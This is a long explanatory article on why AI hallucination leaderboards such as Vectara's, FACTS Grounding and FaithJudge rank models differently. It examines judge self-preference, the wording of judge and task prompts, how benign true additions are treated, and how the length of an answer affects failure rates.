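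The same table allows a rough estimate of each judge's self-preference. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro scores every model generously, the estimate is based on how far each judge scores a model above that judge's own average for all nine, rather than on raw scores. GPT-4o scores itself 5.7 points above its average, while the other two judges score it 2.2 points above theirs, a difference of 3.5 points. The difference is 2.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost exactly zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Self-preference doesn't appear to be equally strong in all three judges, but each estimate comes from a single tested model, so the contrast may be partly chance.

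Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge for the same bias. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick judge their own and each other's answers, 511 from each model. The table shows how many answers each judge flagged.

| Tested model | Flagged by o3-mini | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flagged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
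| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The scores again vary widely. The hallucination rate for o3-mini is 5.7%, 12.5% or 18.4%, depending on the judge. All three judges, one of which is Llama 4 Maverick, rank Llama 4 Maverick last.

The order of the top two models is the opposite of what self-preference would produce. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the fewest flagged answers when o3-mini is the judge, and o3-mini has the fewest when Gemini 2.0 Flash is the judge. But o3-mini's lead is only two answers out of 511, so it could easily be chance.

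A weaker form of self-preference can be present even when the order stays the same. Llama 4 Maverick is stricter overall than the other two judges, but it flagged only 16 more of its own answers than of o3-mini's. The other judges flagged 41 and 43 more of Llama 4 Maverick's answers than of o3-mini's.

FaithJudge may also be less prone to self-preference than FACTS Grounding, because human annotations guide its judge. With only three models, the experiment can't show whether this explains the different result.

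### What happened when FACTS changed its judges

FACTS Grounding v2 changed the judges but not the test questions, so for any model scored under both versions, the difference between the two scores is roughly the effect of the new judging.

This comparison is possible for two Gemini models. LLM Stats lists version 1 scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's technical report on these models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also takes its FACTS Grounding results from Kaggle's board. The report came out in July 2025, five months before version 2, so its FACTS Grounding scores are also from version 1.

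| Model | FACTS Grounding v1 | FACTS Grounding v2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview in v1) | 87.8% | 74.2% | −13.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 69.9% | −15.4 points |

Both models lost about 15 points, and Pro stayed ahead of Flash. The comparison is imperfect because the preview of Pro may differ from the version Google tested later. Results for two models from the same company also can't show whether the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

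The error-rate formula can check whether the new judges explain a fall of this size. Cheng and colleagues tested the old and new judges on a separate set of 320 labelled answers. Their published figures make it possible to work out a and b for each judge:

| Judge, tested on the newer set | a: ungrounded answers passed | b: grounded answers flagged | Flagged share if p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (v1) | 85% | 1% | 3% |
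| GPT-4o (v1) | 71% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v1) | 72% | 21% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (v2) | 51% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-5 (v2) | 32% | 27% | 33% |

If 15% of a model's answers were ungrounded, the three old judges would flag 13% on average and the two new ones 27%. Switching to the new judges would lower the model's score by about 14 points even if its answers stayed the same. This prediction doesn't depend much on the assumed 15%, since the fall would be about 12 points at 5% and 15 points at 20%. The actual falls of 13.6 and 15.4 points are close to it. Part of the change comes from the judge prompt, which Google revised when it introduced the new judges.

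The new judges are also stricter with grounded answers. GPT-5 wrongly flags more than a quarter of them, so a lower score in version 2 doesn't simply mean that the judges found more real errors. But the new judges are better at telling models apart. If two models truly differ by 10 points, their scores would differ by about 3.6 points under the new pair of judges, compared with 1.3 points under the old panel.

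The old judges also did much worse on this set than on the one that Jacovi and colleagues used. GPT-4o passed 71% of the ungrounded answers, up from 32%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 85%, up from 56%. Even with only 60 to 70 ungrounded answers in each set, these changes are too large to be explained by chance. One possible reason is that newer models make subtler mistakes, which older judges miss.

A judge's error rates depend on the answers it grades, which weakens the assumption that it is equally accurate for every tested model. If GPT-4o misses twice as many errors in one collection of answers as in another, it could also miss more errors from one model than from another. A leaderboard that kept the same judge for years might then overrate new models compared with old ones.

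### A panel of judges or one strong judge?

FACTS Grounding uses a panel of judges to limit self-preference, while FaithJudge and Vectara's main board each rely on one judge. If one of three judges adds 3.23 points to its own model's score, the average rises by only 1.1 points.

A panel that averages scores is no more accurate than its best judge, however. Its values of a and b are the means of its judges' values, so its ability to separate models falls between that of its best and worst judges. On the newer set of answers, GPT-5 alone would turn a true 10-point gap into 4.0 points, and adding Gemini 2.5 Flash would reduce that to 3.6. Adding the second judge therefore lowers accuracy a little but makes the scores less dependent on one company's model.

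A majority vote instead combines the judges' verdicts on each answer before scoring, so two judges can overrule a third that wrongly flags a grounded answer. The three original FACTS judges flag 11% of grounded answers on average. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would flag only about 3%. But the judges probably misjudge many of the same passages, so the real improvement would be smaller.

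Tamber and colleagues compared a majority vote with single judges on the four groups of answers that FaithJudge uses. The vote agreed with human annotators more closely than o3-mini did on three groups, but o3-mini did better on question answering. In a separate test on FaithBench summaries with other combinations of judges, o3-mini alone did better than both majority votes, including one that included it. The researchers plan to replace o3-mini when a stronger model becomes available.

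Google also chose a single judge for FACTS Parametric, the recall test. Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro alone with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same. But in this test the judge only compares a short answer with a known correct one, which leaves much less room for disagreement than checking a long response against a document.

The move from three grounding judges to two also affects fairness. In version 1, every model in the first table came from a company that also supplied a judge. In version 2, Google and OpenAI supply the judges, while Anthropic and xAI have models in the test but no judge. If the new judges favoured their own answers by the same 3.23 points as the old ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 would each gain about 1.6 points. That would be enough to reorder Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are within a point of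 one another. It would not close the 7.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the highest-ranked model from a company without a judge.

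## How do the instructions to the model and to the judge change the result?

When Google replaced the judges for FACTS Grounding v2, it also revised the judge prompt. With GPT-5 as the judge, the revision alone cut the pass rate for test answers from 88% to 64%. The instructions to the tested models also differ greatly between Vectara and FACTS, but researchers have measured their effect much less directly.

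### Vectara's old and new task prompts

Vectara rewrote its task prompt when it replaced its articles in November 2025. Several of the rules are new, though Vectara describes the difference as slight. A news report, *AI Models Ranked By Hallucinations*, reproduces the old wording, which told the model to act as a chatbot and write a concise summary "covering the core pieces of information described".

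| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information from outside the passage | Banned | Banned |
| Inference | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Coverage | The core pieces of information | Not mentioned |
| Length | Concise | Concise, and no more than 20% of the passage |
| Preamble or explanation | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Passage that the model cannot summarize | Not mentioned | A fixed refusal sentence |

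The ban on inference would affect even a simple text like the ferry notice. "An afternoon visitor can catch only one ferry" follows from the sailing times, but the notice doesn't state it. The old prompt left some room for a sentence like that, while the new one rules it out.

The new prompt also drops the request for the core information. A model that reports two or three safe facts from a long article follows the new instructions but would not have met the old ones. HHEM checks neither coverage nor length, so it does not penalize a thin summary.

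The prompt changed between the two boards, as did the articles and the judge. Shorter summaries with no inferences should contain fewer unsupported claims, so the new wording probably didn't raise hallucination rates.

### The requests in FACTS Grounding

The requests in FACTS vary from document to document, so there is no single task prompt. Some system instructions also add rules to the basic one, which is to answer only from the document.

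In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, the user asks which famous economists a text mentions, and the system instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. If the text contains only one fact about an economist, the model has to break the format or add two more points. In another example, the user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who do that job. The second question could easily lead a model to speculate beyond what the document supports.

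A model therefore does well on Vectara's board if it restates a small part of the article closely, whereas on FACTS it has to find what the user wants, put it in the required form and write at length without adding anything.

Varied requests also limit how much any one phrase can lower a model's score. A rule in Vectara's prompt that a model handles badly can affect all of its summaries, while a FACTS request that it handles badly affects only one of 1,719 examples.

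### Does rewording the task prompt change the ranking?

To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers have to give the same models the same documents under different prompts. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, did this with 940 pairs of short documents. One document in each pair makes a claim that language models generally accept, and the other makes a conflicting claim that they generally reject, such as a piece of health misinformation. (Some pairs, on questions of opinion, serve as controls.)

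The researchers used three task prompts. The first asked for a summary, the second told the model to reason step by step before summarizing, and the third added a strict instruction to be faithful to the document. A language-model judge checked whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary with a clearly separate disclaimer also counted as faithful.

The table shows the share of faithful summaries for the documents with conflicting claims. Each strict-prompt figure is the plain-prompt rate plus the published change.

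| Tested model | Plain prompt | Strict prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B (Google) | 86.7% | about 80% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 78.6% | about 96% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B (Meta) | 69.6% | about 87% | 54.3% |
| Tulu-3 70B-DPO (Allen Institute for AI) | 65.5% | – | 69.6% |

Gemma led GPT-4o by eight points with the plain prompt but trailed it by about 16 with the strict one. Across the 15 models with published results, the median gain from the strict prompt was 8.8 points, but four models did worse and one did not change.

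Gemma fell because the strict prompt banned any added knowledge, opinion or judgment, which ruled out disclaimers too. With the plain prompt, it often reported a claim and then added a separate disclaimer. On one group of sensitive documents, these disclaimers disappeared under the strict prompt and Gemma's faithfulness rate fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

The step-by-step prompt also moved Llama from four points ahead of Tulu to 15 points behind. The original lead could be due to chance, but the 19-point swing is too large for that.

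Even a generic system prompt can change a model's score. When the researchers removed "You are a helpful assistant" from the step-by-step condition, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.6% to 60.0%, while Tulu-3 70B-DPO's rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. Most models' scores changed much less.

These documents are a special case because they were chosen to conflict with what models believe, unlike those in Vectara and FACTS. On the documents with acceptable claims, every model was already between 94.5% and 99.3% faithful with the plain prompt, so stricter wording could not help much. But with the step-by-step prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99.0% to 42.4% on those documents, and from joint third to last among 22 models. It was often unfaithful because it presented the document as fiction or satire.

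Tests on more ordinary documents have found smaller effects. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people compared human summaries with those of five models. The human summaries' win rate on faithfulness was 68% when the models were given a detailed prompt for the subject area and 74% when they were given a one-sentence instruction, so the models did slightly worse with less guidance. The test used only 120 documents, and chance could explain much of the change.

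More instructions do not always help. A pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), found that an engineered prompt made summaries of scientific abstracts less similar in meaning to the source. Similarity is only a rough measure of grounding, since a summary can resemble its source and still get a number wrong.

The evidence on task prompts is thin. None of these studies tests either of Vectara's prompts or the FACTS instructions. They show that prompt wording can reverse the order of two models, but not that it caused any of the reversals between the leaderboards.

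### Does more reasoning make a model less faithful?

A leaderboard operator can also change how long a model reasons before it answers without changing the prompt. This could matter for the Vectara results, where several well-known reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%.

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had GPT-5 summarize how-to articles, scientific papers and tables at reasoning settings from minimal to high. They scored the summaries with AlignScore and SummaC, two automatic measures of agreement with the source. Both scores fell as reasoning increased, AlignScore more steeply.

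Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are less clear. On scientific papers, increasing the reasoning budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens worsened AlignScore from 0.98 to 0.75 but improved SummaC from 0.48 to 0.53. Each test also used only 100 documents per collection and one summary per document.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that reasoning models are generally less faithful. At its medium setting, GPT-5 had the highest average on both measures, ahead of GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering. FACTS also ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4.1, but the second-hand Vectara figures rank GPT-4.1 higher. AlignScore, like HHEM, is a small trained model, so using a trained classifier does not by itself put GPT-4.1 ahead.

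The kind of question may affect the error rate more than the amount of reasoning does. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares Claude models with extended thinking on and off, using questions about a controlled reference world rather than summaries of documents. Turning thinking on lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions it could answer by reading the context carefully, but raised it from 19.7% to 24.0% on questions about cause and effect, which required it to work out what would happen next. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern.

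In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions establishing that a specific change both improved a model's reasoning and made it less factually reliable. Reasoning settings may cause some inversions, but nobody has shown that they explain the high Vectara rates.

### Seven prompts for the same judge

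The evidence on the judge prompt is much better, at least for FACTS. (HHEM takes no written instructions, so Vectara's closest equivalent is its cut-off of 0.5.) Before launching version 1, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates with each of their three judges on answers that people had already labelled. They report 402 answers, but their percentages fit 406, of which 344 were grounded and 62 were not.

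The templates all have the judge make the same basic decision, but in different ways. The simplest has the judge give one verdict on the whole response. Others have it list and label the sentences first, or use a separate query for each span of text. The most detailed are versions of the sentence-by-sentence prompt that Google chose for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The table shows GPT-4o's results with all seven templates, and the last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

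| Template, with GPT-4o as judge | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers flagged | All answers passed | Gap the judge reports when two models truly differ by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers | 98% | 1% | 99% | 0.0 points |
| One verdict on the whole response | 94% | 1% | 98% | 0.5 points |
| Sentences labelled, then a verdict | 87% | 3% | 95% | 1.0 points |
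| Separate query for each span | 65% | 10% | 86% | 2.5 points |
| Label and reason for each sentence | 53% | 12% | 83% | 3.5 points |
| The same, with stricter rules | 32% | 17% | 75% | 5.1 points |
| Stricter rules and a second check | 18% | 39% | 54% | 4.3 points |

People passed 85% of these answers, while a single judge passes between 54% and 99% of them, depending on the template. With the SimpleQA template, GPT-4o flags ungrounded answers hardly more often than grounded ones, so a ranking based on its verdicts would be almost entirely noise.

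Adding a few sentences to the judge's instructions can change its verdicts substantially. In the stricter version of the sentence-by-sentence template, the judge must treat a claim as unsupported unless it can find indisputable evidence, and must ignore all but trivial world knowledge. With this version, GPT-4o passed 32% of ungrounded answers instead of 53%, but it also flagged 17% of grounded answers instead of 12%. The other two judges also passed fewer ungrounded answers and flagged more grounded ones.

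In the second check, the judge sees only the sentence and the passage it quoted earlier, and decides whether the passage supports the sentence. A sound sentence can fail if the quotation leaves out a necessary detail, which may be why GPT-4o flagged 39% of the grounded answers in this check.

No template was best for every judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when it labelled the sentences and then gave a verdict, passing 45% of ungrounded answers. With that template, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each passed 87%. If Google had given all three judges the same instructions, at least one would have performed much worse.

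Leaderboard designers also choose whether the judge should reason before it gives a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) finds that reasoning makes hallucination detectors more accurate overall but can reduce the share of hallucinations they catch at the cut-offs that matter most to operators.

### How Google chose the prompts

Jacovi and colleagues chose the template with the highest macro-F1 for each judge. Accuracy would have been misleading because most of the answers were grounded. A judge that passed every answer would detect no errors but still be right on 344 of the 406 (85%), more than GPT-4o with its chosen template (81%).

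Macro-F1 avoids this by scoring the judge separately on grounded and ungrounded answers. For each group, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for that group that are correct, and recall is the share of the group that the judge identifies. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values. With the chosen template, GPT-4o passed 285 of the 344 grounded answers and flagged 42 of the 62 ungrounded ones:

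- For grounded answers, precision is 285 ÷ 305 and recall is 285 ÷ 344, so F1 is 87.8%.
- For ungrounded answers, precision is 42 ÷ 101 and recall is 42 ÷ 62, so F1 is 51.5%.

The average is 69.7%. The judge that passes every answer gets an F1 of 91.7% for grounded answers but zero for ungrounded ones, so its macro-F1 is 45.9%.

A judge with a high macro-F1 can still pass too many or too few answers, because its two kinds of mistake may not cancel out. GPT-4o passed 20 ungrounded answers and flagged 59 grounded ones, so it passed 39 fewer answers than people did. This lowers the score by almost ten percentage points.

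With the less strict version of the same template, the judge had a lower macro-F1, 66.8%, but passed 337 answers, seven fewer than people did. That wording would have given a more realistic score but separated good models from bad ones less clearly. Averaging the three judges happened to reduce the bias in version 1. With their chosen templates, the judges passed 82% of the answers on average, close to the 85% that people passed.

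### GPT-5 with the old and new judge prompts

For version 2, Cheng and colleagues compared the original judge prompt with a revised one on their 320 labelled answers. People had passed 252 of these answers, or 79%. Cheng and colleagues call the revision slight but do not print its wording.

The published precision and recall for grounded answers are enough to work out how many answers GPT-5 passed with each prompt. Recall gives the number of grounded answers that passed, and dividing by precision gives the total:

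- Version 1 prompt: 0.9286 × 252 = 234 grounded answers passed, and 234 ÷ 0.8269 = 283 answers passed in total, or 88%.
- Version 2 prompt: 0.7262 × 252 = 183 grounded answers passed, and 183 ÷ 0.8927 = 205 answers passed in total, or 64%.

With the new prompt, GPT-5 passed 22 of the 68 ungrounded answers, down from 49, but flagged 69 grounded answers, up from 18. Its accuracy therefore fell from 79% to 72%, while its macro-F1 rose from 61.8% to 65.2% because it caught many more ungrounded answers.

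The same revision did not make every judge stricter:

| Judge | Answers passed with the version 1 prompt | Answers passed with the version 2 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 283 (88%) | 205 (64%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 278 (87%) | 247 (77%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 307 (96%) | 291 (91%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 273 (85%) | 300 (94%) |

Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, so a developer can't tell from the wording alone which way a new prompt will move a judge.

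Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other judge in version 2, passes 245 answers with the new prompt, or 77%. The average for the two judges is (205 + 245) ÷ 2 = 225 answers, or about 70%. The panel is therefore more than eight points stricter than the human annotators on this set, so people might find fault with fewer than 30% of the responses from a model that scores 70% on FACTS.

The choice of judge and prompt was also very close. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt had a macro-F1 of 64.9%, 0.3 points below GPT-5 with the new one, but it passed 87% of the answers, compared with GPT-5's 64%. With so few ungrounded answers in the set, chance could easily explain that difference in macro-F1. Scores on the leaderboard could have been much higher if Google had picked a combination that tested almost equally well.

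The effect on the ranking is harder to establish because neither FACTS paper ranks the tested models with a rejected judge prompt. If GPT-5 judged every tested model with the same error rates, revising the prompt would only make the true order easier to see, since a real 10-point difference would appear as 4.0 points instead of 2.1.

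## What counts as unsupported, and does a longer answer fail more often?

If a summary of the ferry notice gives the wrong sailing time, any judge should fail it. The summary that mentions County Antrim is harder to judge, because the addition is true and some readers would find it useful. A strict judge fails it but a lenient one may not, so a model that often adds background facts can do well on one board and badly on another. Longer answers are also more likely to fail, because each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake and the boards give only one verdict on the whole answer.

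### Unwanted, benign and questionable

The 11 people who annotated FaithBench, one of the two collections behind FaithJudge, chose from three main labels, which Bao, Li and colleagues define in *FaithBench* (2025):

| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | The source contradicts the claim, or neither the source nor general knowledge supports it | "I ate the pizza" | "I tossed away the pizza" |
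| Benign | The claim goes beyond the source, but general knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it | "President Biden visited Japan today" | "Joe Biden was in Japan today" |
| Questionable | People could disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |

Benign claims include reasonable inferences. For example, one source passage gives the share of minority students at the University of Mississippi and mentions international students from 90 nations. A summary that calls the student body diverse is labeled benign because this is not stated explicitly in the passage but is easy to infer from it.

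The line between benign and unwanted can be hard to draw. The preprint of *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels a summary unwanted because it refers to "cases of the disease" when the source, dated February 2020, mentions only confirmed cases. But Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* treats "COVID-19" as a benign addition to a very similar passage. Both additions are true and depend on the same background knowledge.

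### Which labels count changes the ranking

Bao and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that any of its claims received. They then ranked the models three times, counting one more label each time. The rates are high because the study used articles on which automated detectors often disagreed.

| Tested model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
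| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 53.3% (joint 1st) | 66.7% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 53.3% (joint 1st) | 61.3% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (joint 3rd) | 54.7% (3rd) | 68.0% (3rd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (joint 3rd) | 61.3% (4th) | 82.7% (7th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% (5th) | 66.7% (6th) | 77.3% (5th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6th) | 64.0% (5th) | 69.3% (4th) |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% (7th) | 74.7% (7th) | 80.0% (6th) |
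| Command R | 68.0% (8th) | 84.0% (10th) | 92.0% (10th) |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% (9th) | 77.3% (8th) | 84.0% (8th) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% (10th) | 78.7% (9th) | 85.3% (9th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from joint third to seventh, while Gemini 1.5 Flash rises from sixth to fourth. The worst label was "benign" on 16 of Claude's 75 summaries but only four of Gemini's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

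Seven of the 45 pairs of models change order between the first and last columns, and three of those involve Claude. Some of the other changes may be due to chance, since each model has only 75 summaries. For instance, the two GPT models differ by three summaries in the first column and by four in the opposite direction in the last.

### How the boards treat true additions

HHEM's input doesn't include the ban on outside knowledge and inference in Vectara's task prompt, but a true addition can still lower its score sharply. DeepSeek-R1 described *Rio* as an "animated" film, which the source had not, and Vectara found that this word contributed most to the low HHEM score.

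FACTS Grounding also bans outside knowledge, but it leaves more room for inference. Jacovi and colleagues expect models to combine information they can derive from the document. The exception for trivial world knowledge in their stricter judge prompt would probably cover "Joe" Biden, but it is less clear whether it would cover "animated".

FaithJudge usually does not flag benign additions. Tamber and colleagues tested it on the FaithBench summaries, this time labelled by majority vote. It flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%), 38 of the 67 questionable ones (57%) and 34 of the 84 benign ones (40%). It also flagged 13% of the summaries that annotators considered consistent with the source. Giving the judge a separate "benign" option helped little, since it chose that option for only ten of the 84 benign summaries.

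### Why DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its reasoning model R1 on an earlier model, V3. On Vectara's old articles, R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for V3. In *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara also scored the summaries with the FACTS v1 method, using two of that method's three judges at a time.

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gap |
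|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 10.4 points |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.4 points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.2 points |

V3 scores better with every judge, but the gap is about eight times as large with HHEM as with the language-model judges. With roughly 1,000 summaries per model, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

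Vectara then asked five people to check 50 pairs of summaries. Each pair covered the same article, and HHEM had flagged one summary but not the other.

| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, but 26 of those 27 were benign, so the two models had almost the same number that were not benign. In one benign case, R1 called the television programme *Weekly Idol* South Korean, which is true but not in the source. In another, the source described plants in a "grow house" and R1 called them cannabis.

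Vectara chose pairs on which HHEM's verdicts differed and acknowledges that this may have inflated R1's benign share. If HHEM reacts strongly to true additions, such pairs will contain many of them. These pairs therefore don't show that 26/27 of the full 10.4-point gap was benign.

Vectara also tried a language-model judge with the reasoning prompt from FACTS. It agreed with the annotators on only 17% of R1's summaries, compared with 88% for HHEM. Vectara presents this as a reason to prefer HHEM, but a judge that flagged every summary would have agreed on 92%, because the annotators had marked 46 of the 50 as hallucinated. The low agreement is more useful as a sign that the FACTS-style judge passed most of the true additions, which would explain why it found such a small gap between R1 and V3.

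Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the main cause of R1's high hallucination rate. When Vectara gave V3 the reasoning that R1 produced for each article, V3's rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. Vectara suggests that R1 is "overhelping", possibly because of how DeepSeek trained it. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara similarly blamed fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that failed to preserve R1's other abilities. Vectara's experiment did not test the effect of training, so this remains a hypothesis.

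### Do true additions explain the other reasoning models?

The same explanation could apply to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which do badly on Vectara's new board but well on FACTS. If many of their flagged summaries contain only minor true additions, HHEM would penalize them more than the FACTS judges do.

A later version of R1, R1-0528, shows a similar pattern. In Vectara's table of 12 August 2025, it has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o, at 7.7% to 1.5%. On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, it has the lower rate, at 9.78% to 15.85%. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. FaithJudge's leniency towards benign additions may be one reason for the reversal, but FaithJudge also uses different articles and tasks, and the two boards may have tested different versions of GPT-4o.

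However, some reasoning models also do badly on FACTS. Cheng and colleagues report scores of 36.2% for o3 and 29.3% for o4-mini, both below the 45.6% for the non-reasoning GPT-4.1. And more reasoning doesn't always hurt on Vectara's board. On the old articles, GPT-5's hallucination rate was 4.9% at its minimal reasoning setting and 1.4% at its high one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was almost the same with thinking on (4.5%) as with it off (4.4%).

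True additions therefore account for much of R1's excess in the sample people checked, but they are only a plausible explanation for the newer models' high rates. Vectara doesn't separate benign hallucinations from the rest in its launch results for the new board. To test the explanation, people would need to label a random sample of the summaries HHEM flagged. Rates have remained high since the launch. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a secondary source, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0% on Vectara's board in May 2026.

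### Why longer answers fail more often

Because one ungrounded claim is enough to fail a FACTS response, longer answers carry more risk. Suppose that each sentence has the same chance, e, of containing an ungrounded claim, and that an error in one sentence doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that a sentence is sound is 1 − e, so the chance that all n sentences are sound is (1 − e)^n. The response fails in every other case:

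failure rate = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If each sentence has a 1% chance of error, a five-sentence answer fails 4.9% of the time and a 25-sentence answer fails 22% of the time. When the failure rate is low, doubling the answer's length raises it by nearly as much as doubling the error rate per sentence.

Two models with the same error rate per sentence can therefore swap places if different tasks change how much each one writes. In this example, both have an error rate of 1% per sentence:

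| Task | Model A writes | Model A fails | Model B writes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | 5 sentences | 4.9% | 6 sentences | 5.9% |
| Open-ended questions | 25 sentences | 22.2% | 12 sentences | 11.4% |

Model A ranks first on summaries and second on questions. A model with a lower error rate per sentence can even rank below one with a higher rate. If model B made errors in 2% of its sentences but its answers were only five sentences long, 9.6% of them would fail, which is still a lower rate than for model A's 25-sentence answers.

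Length could also help explain why Gemini 3 Pro has a 13.6% hallucination rate at Vectara, while 31.0% of its FACTS responses count as inaccurate. If 2.4% of sentences contained an error, about 13.6% of six-sentence summaries and 31% of 15-sentence answers would contain at least one. These lengths are invented, and the FACTS figure includes ineligible responses, so the calculation shows only that a gap this large could arise without a higher error rate per sentence on FACTS.

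A judge's false alarms add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flagged 1.25% of grounded sentences, it would reject 27% of fully grounded 25-sentence answers. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 27% of grounded answers in Google's test of the version 2 judges.

The effect of length is probably smaller than the formula predicts, because errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads one figure may repeat it in three sentences of the same answer, which makes one answer fail instead of three.

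### What Vectara's summary lengths show

HHEM gives the whole summary one score, so one small addition may not push the score below 0.5. The formula is only a rough guide to Vectara's board, but the board lists summary lengths, so readers can check whether longer summaries do worse.

Longer answers do fail more often on average. In Vectara's table of 12 August 2025, 18 models wrote summaries that averaged at least 100 words, and their median hallucination rate was 8.7%. Another 18 averaged fewer than 65 words and had a median rate of 4.5%. But rates within the shorter group ranged from 0.8% to 24.8%, so length is a minor factor for many models. The groups also contain different kinds of models, which may account for part of the gap.

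The next table uses the formula to estimate an error rate per sentence, assuming 20 words per sentence.

| Tested model | Average summary | Hallucination rate | Estimated errors per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.2 words | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1 words | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 138.9 words | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.9 words | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 201.5 words | 16.1% | 1.7% |
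| Gemini 1.5 Flash-002 | 59.4 words | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116.0 words | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The original R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, so length can't explain its result. Whatever R1 added took the place of other content.

For R1-0528, length matters much more. Its hallucination rate is about twice V3's, but its estimated error rate per sentence is only slightly higher. If V3 made errors at its usual rate per sentence in summaries as long as R1-0528's, its hallucination rate would be about 6.1%, closing more than half of the gap. The same calculation for QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, closes a little over two-fifths of its gap with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

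Gemini 1.5 Flash-002 has a lower hallucination rate than Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude has a lower estimated error rate per sentence because its summaries are nearly twice as long. The gap between their hallucination rates is small enough to be due to chance, so this example shows how summary length can affect the ranking but doesn't prove that Claude is less prone to error.

The 20% length limit in Vectara's new prompt prevents extreme cases, but models can still differ widely in length within it. On a 1,000-word article, one model could write 60 words and another 200.

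### Would scoring each claim be fairer?

A leaderboard could instead report the share of claims that are ungrounded, which would stop long answers from failing simply because they contain more claims. But the judge would then have to be reliable on individual claims, and the evidence on that is mixed.

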